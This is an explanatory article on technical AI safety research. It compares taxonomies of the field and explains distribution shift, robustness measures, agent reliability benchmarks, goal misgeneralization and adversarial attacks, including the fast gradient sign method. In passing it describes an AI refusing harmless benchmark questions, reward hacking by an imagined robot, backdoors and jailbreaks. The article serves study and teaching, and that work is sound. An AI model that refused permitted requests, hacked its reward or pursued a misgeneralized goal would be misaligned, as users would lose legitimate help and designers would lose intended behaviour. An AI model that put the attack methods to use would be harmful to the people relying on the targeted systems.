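# The Subfields of Technical AI Safety Research and the Question of What Counts as Safety Research

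## What the field is said to include

Technical AI safety research is research on how to build, test and supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that they do not cause harm. Most descriptions of it start with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and behaviour its designers or users intend, and then list several other subjects. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving acceptably when conditions change. Work on adversarial attacks deals with inputs chosen to cause a model to make mistakes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input lies outside what training prepared a model to handle. Explainability covers methods that give people an account of why a model produced a given output, and failure analysis is the search for the specific ways a component or system can fail.

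Researchers mostly agree on these names, but much less on how the subjects fit together and where the field ends. Since 2016 they have drawn up a series of lists, each with its own headings. A few ideas from machine learning make those lists easier to understand.

### Models, data and systems

Machine learning, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it, is the subfield of AI "in which computers learn patterns and form associations based on data". Engineers who want a program to recognise stop signs do not write rules about red octagons. They write a program with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, show it labelled pictures, and let an algorithm nudge the weights until the program's answers come close to the labels. In symbols, the program turns an input x into an output f_θ(x), where θ stands for all the weights together, and training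 looks for the θ that makes the average error small:

average error = (1/n) × [L(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of examples, y₁ is the wanted answer for input x₁, and L measures how wrong an answer is. The trained model is the program with its final weights. A large language model, the kind inside a chatbot, is trained in a similar way on web-scale text, then trained further on how to respond. Other models learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more of it. The formula the designers use to score the program, whether by error or reward, is its objective function.

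Nobody can read the weights of a large model the way a programmer reads code. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that such models rarely handle every test case correctly and that short patches cannot make them error-free.

A model may have low error on its training examples only because it memorised them, so developers hold back other examples as test data and measure the error on those. A benchmark is a standardised assessment of this kind that lets people compare models on a particular capability or tendency. One popular benchmark scores models on software tasks that take human professionals anywhere from seconds to hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns of consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what the agents do reliably in real work.

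One source of such gaps is distribution shift, a difference between the training distribution (the population of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training data came) and the inputs a model receives in use. Ordinary test data come from the same population as the training data, so a good test score is evidence only of how well the model performs on that population. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that does very badly on noisy speech and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. The paper compares the situation to an unwritten contract under which most machine-learning systems are required to work well only if the inputs in use follow the training distribution exactly, a condition it calls "difficult to check and rare in practice".

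Casper and Mindermann reserve the term "AI system" for one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use. A safety result about a model covers only part of the system, because the other components can make it safer or less safe. A company can make its chatbot safer without changing the model by adding a filter that checks each reply, though anyone who downloads a model with public weights can leave the filter off. Conversely, the same language model often complies with harmful requests more readily when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot.

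Researchers use the word "alignment" in different ways. A common definition covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but Casper and Mindermann concede that current research in effect deals only with behaviour, since scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. In practice, then, alignment means "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". They define robustness in nearly the same way, as continuing to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, which would make it a form of alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues use "alignment" much more narrowly, to mean building models that represent and safely optimise "hard-to-specify human values". Under their definition, a model could be very robust without being aligned.

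### From accidents to hazards, 2016 to 2021

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was one of the first technical agendas for the field. It is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". It sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

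The designer may have written the wrong objective function. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over the vase in its path (negative side effects), and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). In other cases the designer knows what is wanted but is unable to check it often. The robot should ask before throwing out a stray phone, but it cannot ask about every object on the floor (scalable oversight). Finally, the objective may be right but the learning may go badly. The robot experiments with its mop and puts the wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or it uses in an office the harsh cleaning materials that worked on a factory floor (distributional shift).

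Amodei and colleagues' list includes two subjects from the usual description of the field, robustness and OOD detection, and treats them as one problem. A model given unfamiliar inputs should often perform well on them, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The paper mentions security and transparency only at the end, among "related problems" that also include privacy, fairness, abuse and policy. Leaving security off the main list makes sense because an attack is not an accident. The omission of transparency is harder to explain, since understanding a model is one obvious way to foresee an accident, and the paper acknowledges that the related problems overlap with its own.

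A year later Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, turned a similar idea into something close to a test. They built a suite of small environments for reinforcement-learning agents. In each one the agent sees a reward function, while a second, hidden function scores how well it complies with the safe behaviour its designers intended. If the two functions differ, the environment poses a specification problem, because the agent is pursuing the wrong objective. If they match and the agent still does badly, the problem is one of robustness. The scheme lists adversaries with distribution shift as things a system has to be robust to, which moves them from the appendix to the main list.

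In 2018 DeepMind's safety team divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a workshop that used these three areas to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Specification, which meant defining the system's purpose, included reward hacking, side effects, preference learning and fairness. The organisers placed adaptation (including recognising that a context is new), verification, worst-case robustness and safe exploration under robustness. Assurance, which meant monitoring and controlling the system's activity, included interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop the system).

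Fairness and privacy, both called "related problems" in 2016, were now part of the field. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 tutorial at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, explains fairness as a specification problem. A data set full of historical bias is only a surrogate for what the designers want, so a model that faithfully learns the bias has a bad specification. The three areas also spread into policy work. CSET built a series of briefings on them and described AI safety as an area of machine-learning research that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour and develops tools against it.

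The third area, assurance, does not fit the earlier test as neatly, though. Specification and robustness are kinds of fault, while assurance is the activity of looking for both. An interpretability tool might reveal that a model is pursuing the wrong objective or that it fails on blurry images. From this point on, all the lists mix problems with ways of working on them to some extent.

Hendrycks and colleagues, including *Concrete Problems* co-authors John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, divided the field by how research deals with hazards. Robustness research helps models withstand hazards, monitoring research identifies hazards, and alignment research steers models. Research on "systemic safety" reduces hazards in how people deploy and handle models, for example by using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

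Robustness here covers both unusual situations and deliberate attacks. For example, a car should ignore a stop sign on an open gate or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, and a detector should still catch malware that its writer has altered to evade it. Monitoring includes anomaly detection, calibration (the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right), and the search for backdoors, which are hidden misbehaviours that an attacker has trained into a model and can trigger at will. This division separates handling unfamiliar situations from detecting them, which had been two parts of one problem in 2016.

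The paper also defines ML safety as a whole, as research that tries to make "the adoption of ML more beneficial". Its emphasis falls on long-term risks and on long-tail ones, which are rare and extreme. The quoted phrase alone would include almost anything, since a more accurate tumour classifier also makes the adoption of ML more beneficial. Only the emphasis narrows the definition, along with a further remark that the focus is on cases where greater capability can be expected to reduce safety, or where the problem looks likely to get harder within the decade. This is a reasonable way to set priorities but a soft boundary, because an emphasis does not rule anything out.

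### The lists of 2025 and 2026

Individual researchers have their own classifications. One from 2025, offered as a rough attempt, separates adversarial attacks from distribution shift, which DeepMind and Hendrycks had grouped together. It puts adversarial attacks with privacy and model theft, and distribution shift (including OOD detection) with uncertainty and safe reinforcement learning. Interpretability heads another group. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for flaws in a model, goes with benchmarks and other evaluations. Fairness is again peripheral, listed among topics relevant to safety but less associated with the term.

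The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue from the group Arb Research, is far larger, with some 800 links. Its compilers define AI safety as technical work meant to keep future cognitive systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world". They exclude misuse, policy and much other work that they consider relevant. According to the project's *Methodology* page, the main division used to be between controlling models and understanding them, and is now between black-box and white-box work. Black-box researchers study and shape what a model does, mostly from the outside, while white-box researchers examine its internal computation. In the catalogue, "white-box" is more or less a synonym for interpretability.

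The compilers acknowledge that the split is imperfect. Their black-box part includes "steering", which manipulates a model's internal representations, while evaluations, theory and several other kinds of work have their own top-level headings. Some work also appears in more than one place. How they gathered the material matters as much as the headings. They collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 safety researchers, posts from two online forums, and links from newsletters and conference pages. This search would probably miss a paper on OOD detection for hospital scanners by people who never use the word "safety".

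The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the closest thing to an official list. It grew out of a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some from AI companies and government safety institutes. It divides the field roughly by stages in a system's life. Risk assessment estimates how severe and how likely harms are. Development covers specifying the desired behaviour, building a system that follows it and verifying that it does. Control means monitoring the system once it runs and intervening where necessary. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for the failures that get through. The 2025 edition had only the first three areas. The contributors made resilience a separate area because growing numbers of misuse incidents and malfunctions had persuaded them that prevention would not be enough.

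This scheme uses DeepMind's vocabulary with a changed meaning. Krakovna used "assurance" to mean monitoring and controlling a system. The 2026 glossary defines it more broadly as the process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and uses "control" for looking after a running system. The glossary includes a warning that other authors use non-equivalent definitions.

The scope statement limits the Consensus to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes AI policy research. It also restricts the discussion mainly to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform or adapt to a wide range of tasks, so narrow systems "such as self-driving cars" are out of scope. This exclusion is striking because self-driving cars were a favourite example of Hendrycks and colleagues only five years earlier. In a later passage on hazardous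 capabilities, Casper and Mindermann observe that even a car that drove better than any human would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it can do only one thing. That is true, but such a car could still hit someone. They return to self-driving cars in the part on red-teaming, where they note that a car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars.

### Where the five subjects end up

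| List | Robustness | Adversarial attacks | OOD detection | Explainability | Failure analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Distributional shift | Related problem (security) | Distributional shift | Related problem (transparency) | Omitted as a subject; the five problems are types of failure |
| Krakovna, 2019 (DeepMind's division) | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness, under adaptation | Assurance | Omitted; nearest is monitoring, in assurance |
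| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Robustness | Robustness | Monitoring | Monitoring (inspecting models, faithful explanations) | Stress tests in robustness; tracing anomalies in monitoring |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* | Only "goal robustness", in black-box work | Black-box safeguards; red-teaming in evaluations | Omitted; nearest is a kind of anomaly detection, in theory | White-box work | Omitted; nearest is red-teaming, in evaluations |
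| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | Development | Development | Control, as anomaly detectors | Development, under verification; monitoring of written reasoning in control | Risk assessment |

The names along the top are familiar to everyone who made these lists, but their places change because the lists divide the field by different principles. The 2016 list and most of the 2019 list divide it by type of problem, the 2021 list by response to a hazard, the 2025 list by degree of access to the model, and the 2026 list by stage of the system's life. No experiment could show that one of these principles is correct. Someone deciding when to run each check will want stages, and someone who has a model's outputs but not its weights will care a good deal about access.

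Many topics change category without changing in substance. OOD detection has been listed under robustness, monitoring and control, and its methods are the same in all three. Failure analysis moves for a better reason. It examines whole systems, including people, whereas most of the lists sort properties of models or techniques for changing them. The Consensus has an obvious place for failure analysis because it treats system safety as a subject in its own right, including whether a company that finds worrying behaviour in its model will escalate the matter or play it down.

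Other differences determine whether a piece of work belongs to the field at all. One example is training a car's camera model to read stop signs correctly even after vandals have covered them with stickers. In 2016 this would have counted as security, a related problem. Under DeepMind's division it is robustness research, and for Hendrycks and colleagues it is close to the centre of the field. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* would probably exclude it, since the review focuses on future systems and large unintended effects. Casper and Mindermann would exclude it because the car is a narrow system.

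Stated scopes do not always match contents, either. The Shallow Review lists misuse among the topics it excludes, but it has sections on two subjects that are largely about misuse: safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions) and tests of models' knowledge of how to make biological and chemical weapons.

So a definition of the field needs more than a list of subfields. It has to specify whether it covers all machine learning systems or only general-purpose ones, and whether it includes harm caused by attackers or malicious users as well as accidental harm. It also has to specify how severe the harm must be and whether harm from existing systems is enough. Finally, it needs a rule for deciding whether a given paper is safety research. Rival proposals base this on the aim of preventing harm, a concern with catastrophe, or the use of safety engineering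 methods. The hardest cases are probably improvements that make a model both safer and more capable. The word "merely" in the Singapore wording allows these to count, but the wording doesn't specify how much of the gain has to be in trustworthiness.

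## Robustness to changed conditions

Robustness covers changes in conditions that happen by chance as well as changes that an attacker makes. Attacks are a separate subject because attackers look for the change that does the most damage. Most changes happen by chance. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a customer words a request in an unusual way, and a model that passed its tests starts making mistakes.

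Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss under the training distribution, P:

average loss = E_P[L(f_θ(x), y)]

Here E_P means the average over examples from P, and L again measures how wrong an answer is. A robust model also has to do well on a whole family 𝒬 of distributions near P. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the quantity to keep low as the loss on the worst member of the family:

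worst-case loss = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L(f_θ(x), y)]

A model's average error can be much lower than its error on one kind of input. Suppose a model gets 1% of common pictures wrong and 60% of an unusual kind that makes up 5% of the data. Its average error is about 4%, but a user who has only the unusual kind will see an error rate of 60%.

A model is therefore robust only relative to the family 𝒬. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad family can lead to overly pessimistic models, optimised for implausible conditions. A narrow family, however, may leave out the change that happens in practice.

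### How the data can change

Distribution shift comes in several kinds, depending on which part of the relation between inputs and answers changes. In a model that reads chest X-rays, for example, x is the image and y is whether the patient has pneumonia.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, an emergency department might use a different make of scanner from the wards and store its images with the colours inverted. In label shift, the mix of answers, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. Pneumonia might appear in a third of one hospital's images and in one in a hundred of another's. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. One hospital might label an image positive whenever the radiologist mentions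 pneumonia as a possibility, while another uses a stricter standard.

Corruption is damage to the input, such as blur, noise or heavy compression. It is usually a form of covariate shift, but researchers tend to treat it separately because they can produce it on demand.

The scanners, the disease rates and the labelling habits all come from a real study, and there they came mixed together.

### The X-ray study

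In 2018 several research groups had networks that could find disease in X-rays, and had tested them on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well such networks worked on images from other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one pneumonia network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and held back a fifth of the patients for testing. None of these networks was trained on the Indiana images, which were used to test performance at outside hospitals.

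They measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals did very well on test images from those hospitals, but worse on images from Indiana. Part of the explanation was the difference in disease rates. Mount Sinai's records marked 34.2% of images as pneumonia and NIH's only 1.2%, so knowing which hospital an image came from was enough to make a good guess. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861 on the mixed test set.

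Another network, trained to tell the hospitals apart, correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the token was hardly necessary, because in a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

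This is shortcut learning, in which a model comes to rely on a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but has no lasting connection with it. The team ran a further experiment to find out whether the pneumonia network had recognised the hospital, since showing that a network can do so does not prove that this one did. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same total amount of pneumonia but different splits. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on its own hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network's score on its own hospitals rose and the gap between that score and the Indiana score widened.

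When Zech and colleagues tested the jointly trained network on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, no better than its 0.815 in Indiana. Mixing two very different hospitals had inflated its combined score to 0.931. The results are therefore more complicated than the common account of a model that collapsed at a new hospital. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so its scores are imprecise, and neither network trained on a single hospital did significantly worse there than at its own hospital.

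Staying within one hospital does not guarantee stable conditions either. A network could separate Mount Sinai's ward images from its emergency images without error, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates. Data can also change over time. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier scored 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection period was mostly later.

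### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is data augmentation. Developers alter a training image in a way that doesn't change the correct answer, such as cropping it, blurring it or inverting its colours, and train on the altered copy with the original label. The model can then no longer lower its loss by relying on whatever the alteration destroys, but this only covers differences that developers anticipate. Blanking out the corners would hide the metal token from the X-ray network, but the network could identify the hospital from so many other regions that the shortcut would probably survive.

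Domain adaptation starts from data collected where the model is going to work. A basic version reweights the training examples. Under label shift, pneumonia images look alike in both places and only their share differs, so developers can multiply each example's loss by its answer's share in the new place, q(y), divided by its share in the old one, p(y):

E_Q[L] = E_P[(q(y) / p(y)) × L]

To prepare a Mount Sinai model for NIH, developers would count each pneumonia image about 0.035 times (1.2 / 34.2) and each other image about 1.5 times (98.8 / 65.8). For covariate shift, the weight is q(x) / p(x) instead. Reweighting fails if the new setting has inputs that never occur in the training data, because there are no examples of them to reweight. It also fails under concept shift, and since these two hospitals labelled their images differently, it would have fixed only part of the problem. Developers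 with some labelled examples from the new setting can continue training on those, which is a form of transfer learning.

Both methods need either a guess about the changes or data from the destination. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, instead needs a list of groups in the training data. Its objective is

min over θ of max over g of E_{P_g}[L(f_θ(x), y)]

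where P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. The family 𝒬 consists of every possible mixture of the groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses and can never exceed the largest of them, so it is enough to watch the worst group. Training goes back and forth: the algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss, adjusts θ to reduce the weighted loss, and repeats.

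Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% for its worst combination of bird type and background.

Group DRO did not solve this by itself. A large network can fit every training picture perfectly, including the 56 rare ones, so the worst group's training loss is already close to zero and the method has little left to reduce. It still raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on the bird pictures, but accuracy stayed at 41.1% on a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of faces. When the researchers also kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by ending training early, worst-group accuracy reached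 86.0% on birds and 88.3% on faces. Average accuracy on birds fell to 93.2%, about four points below the ordinary network.

That trade-off seems worthwhile in a hospital. But someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand to define the groups, and in the X-ray study people found the inverted colours only by going through the images by hand. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, list augmentation and transfer learning among the ways to make systems more robust, but point out that there is no automated way to check whether a system is general enough to avoid unsafe outputs. Developers therefore have to rely on testing and on methods for recognising shifted inputs as they arrive.

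### Effective robustness

Robustness tests can mislead because a model that is better overall will usually be better under distribution shift too. Its makers may credit a robustness technique with what was really a general improvement. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted test, but it lost 14 percentage points and the first lost only 5.

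Their solution is to ask what accuracy under shift one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. They plotted 78 standard models, all trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. The points lay almost exactly on a line once both axes used the logit scale, which *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) writes as ln(a) − ln(1 − a) for an accuracy a. The line gives the expected shifted accuracy, β. Effective robustness is the distance above it:

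ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy under shift. Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 81% for one with 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second of −5.

Taori and colleagues used this measure to test 204 models under 213 conditions. They found that most robustness techniques of the time provided no robustness to natural shifts, such as a fresh collection of photographs. A model's robustness to artificial noise and blur was a poor predictor of its robustness to new photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main technique that helped, but the gains were small, at 2.1 points for one model and 1.5 for others trained on a billion Instagram images. One network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line. *Accuracy on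 the Line* (2021) later placed two CLIP models, trained on extra data, well above it.

A technique can have a high ρ and still make a model less accurate under changed conditions. Networks hardened against attackers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on slightly different frames of the same video, but hardening made comparable networks 8.5 points less accurate on those frames because it reduced their ordinary accuracy so much. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique brings, and count a technique as useful only if both numbers are positive. How far robustness is just capability is a larger question, but ρ at least lets researchers pose it in numerical terms.

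### Agents and repeated tries

An AI agent uses tools over a long series of steps, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per picture. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a small error early on can cascade into high-impact actions. An agent also faces conditions that a classifier doesn't, such as a website that times out.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat robustness as one of four parts of reliability. The others are consistency across repeated runs, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety, by which they mean limited harm when something goes wrong. They leave attackers out. Their robustness score is a ratio:

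robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1)

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on 165 general research tasks (the GAIA benchmark) and 26 customer-service tasks (τ-bench). Each agent attempted every task five times. They then made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data and tool interfaces, and reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning.

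Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, though the researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes agents face in practice. Reworded requests were harder. Some agents that recovered from a broken tool did noticeably worse when the wording changed, especially on the research tasks, where a slightly different reading of the request can lead an agent to start a different search.

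Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little over 24 months of releases while accuracy climbed. Consistency was a weak point. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five score 1, and three out of five score 0.04. Five failures out of five also score 1, because the formula measures only whether the outcomes are the same, and accuracy is scored separately. The results come from two benchmarks, with one set-up for each, so they are limited evidence about agents in general, and newer models have since been released.

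Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested some of those newer models in November with *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of easy questions. Typical tasks are counting the coffee mugs without steam or reading the colours of letters in a neon sign. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

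This standard is severe enough that one miss in six tries at a single question lowers a model's score for the family from 1 to 1/3, even if it never misses the others, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries out of six avoid the miss. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-answer measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the sixteen-answer measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on the first measure but 29.4 points behind on the second, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. The weakest model scored 68.7% and 18.6%.

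If the errors of the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell at random on 2.2% of tries, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 70% of the time, so its errors must cluster on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model always fails and half to questions that it sometimes fails. The consistent failures look more like a robustness problem in the older sense. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely missed the other three. Misreading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

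The researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, so the figures are not error rates for everyday use. The figures also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody had the human testers answer sixteen times. Individual testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models. Still, for someone who wants to run a model unattended, the sixteen-answer figure is more relevant than the single-try one.

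### The right skill and the wrong goal

All the failures so far involve a system that gets worse at its task, but a reinforcement learning agent can also keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal. The experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) included CoinRun, a video game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts another of the experiments, in which agents opened chests with keys. The agents trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, they kept collecting all of them, though only half were useful.

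*CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the game of the same name, defines goal misgeneralisation using two reward functions, the intended reward R and another reward R′. The agent behaves as if maximising R′ both in training and in the new conditions, but this looks the same as maximising R only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions, which rules out a CoinRun agent that misses the coin because it cannot jump far enough.

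This could be classed as a robustness failure or an alignment failure. By the formal definition it is a robustness failure, since the agent does well under P and badly under a distribution close to it. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey also class it as one in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2017 suite of small test environments distinguishes specification problems from robustness problems, and by that distinction this is a robustness problem, because the reward was correct and the agent still went wrong. The agent failed because "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, much as "has pneumonia" and "comes from Mount Sinai" overlapped in the X-rays. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in general terms that training which leaves two goals indistinguishable may produce an agent that pursues the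 wrong one elsewhere.

One remedy for goal misgeneralization even resembles group DRO. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents on the levels with the greatest regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. Levels where the two goals call for different behavior have a large gap, so they come up in training. Choosing the levels with the lowest reward can fail, because some levels offer little reward to any agent.

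Pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions is arguably an alignment failure because a standard fix for poor robustness would make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores them. Better predictions will help an agent that is clumsy in new conditions, but if the scoring is biased, they make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The potential harm also differs, since an incompetent agent mostly gets nothing done, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

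*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) divides robustness into robustness of capability and robustness of alignment. This distinction seems right. In a game that rewards reaching a coin, an agent that freezes at the start and one that runs past the coin both earn nothing. A single robustness score would not distinguish them, though they need different fixes. To measure the difference, William_S, a reader of the post, suggested inferring which reward the agent seems to be pursuing in the new conditions, then checking how much training a fresh system needs to pursue it equally well. If it needs a lot, the original agent has kept its capability in the new conditions.

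It is much harder to measure which objective a model has learned outside games. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that fine-tuning may reward a language model for appearing correct instead of succeeding at the task, and researchers have no sign as visible as a game's coin to tell them which of the two the model has learned. Supervising each step of the model's reasoning can expose errors early, but the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that such supervision would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

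## Adversarial attacks and defences

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Interest in the subject grew after researchers found that altering a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Many later papers treated the slight alteration as part of the definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, require only that an attacker supplied the input. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can get it past a copyright detector by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, since viewers don't mind changes they can see.

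Any claim that a model withstands attack needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Against a malware detector, for example, the attacker wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the network and its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. For attacks on images, a typical limit is that no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could, for instance, replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

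### Many small changes

Training looks for weights that make the loss small. An attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a change δ to the input that makes the loss large:

max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here S is the set of changes that the threat model permits. Under the rule about brightness levels, S contains every δ whose entries are all at most ε in absolute value, where ε is 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit.

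A very simple model illustrates why tiny changes to an image can matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one picture scores 0.8. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of its range, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, and the model no longer answers "cat".

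Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changing each of n pixels by up to a limit ε can move the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. In a picture of 100 pixels, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.01.

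Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If each of the 10,000 pixels moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger.

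Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a network in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y))

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply it rises. The method keeps only the direction and changes each pixel by ε. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people can still read such digits easily.

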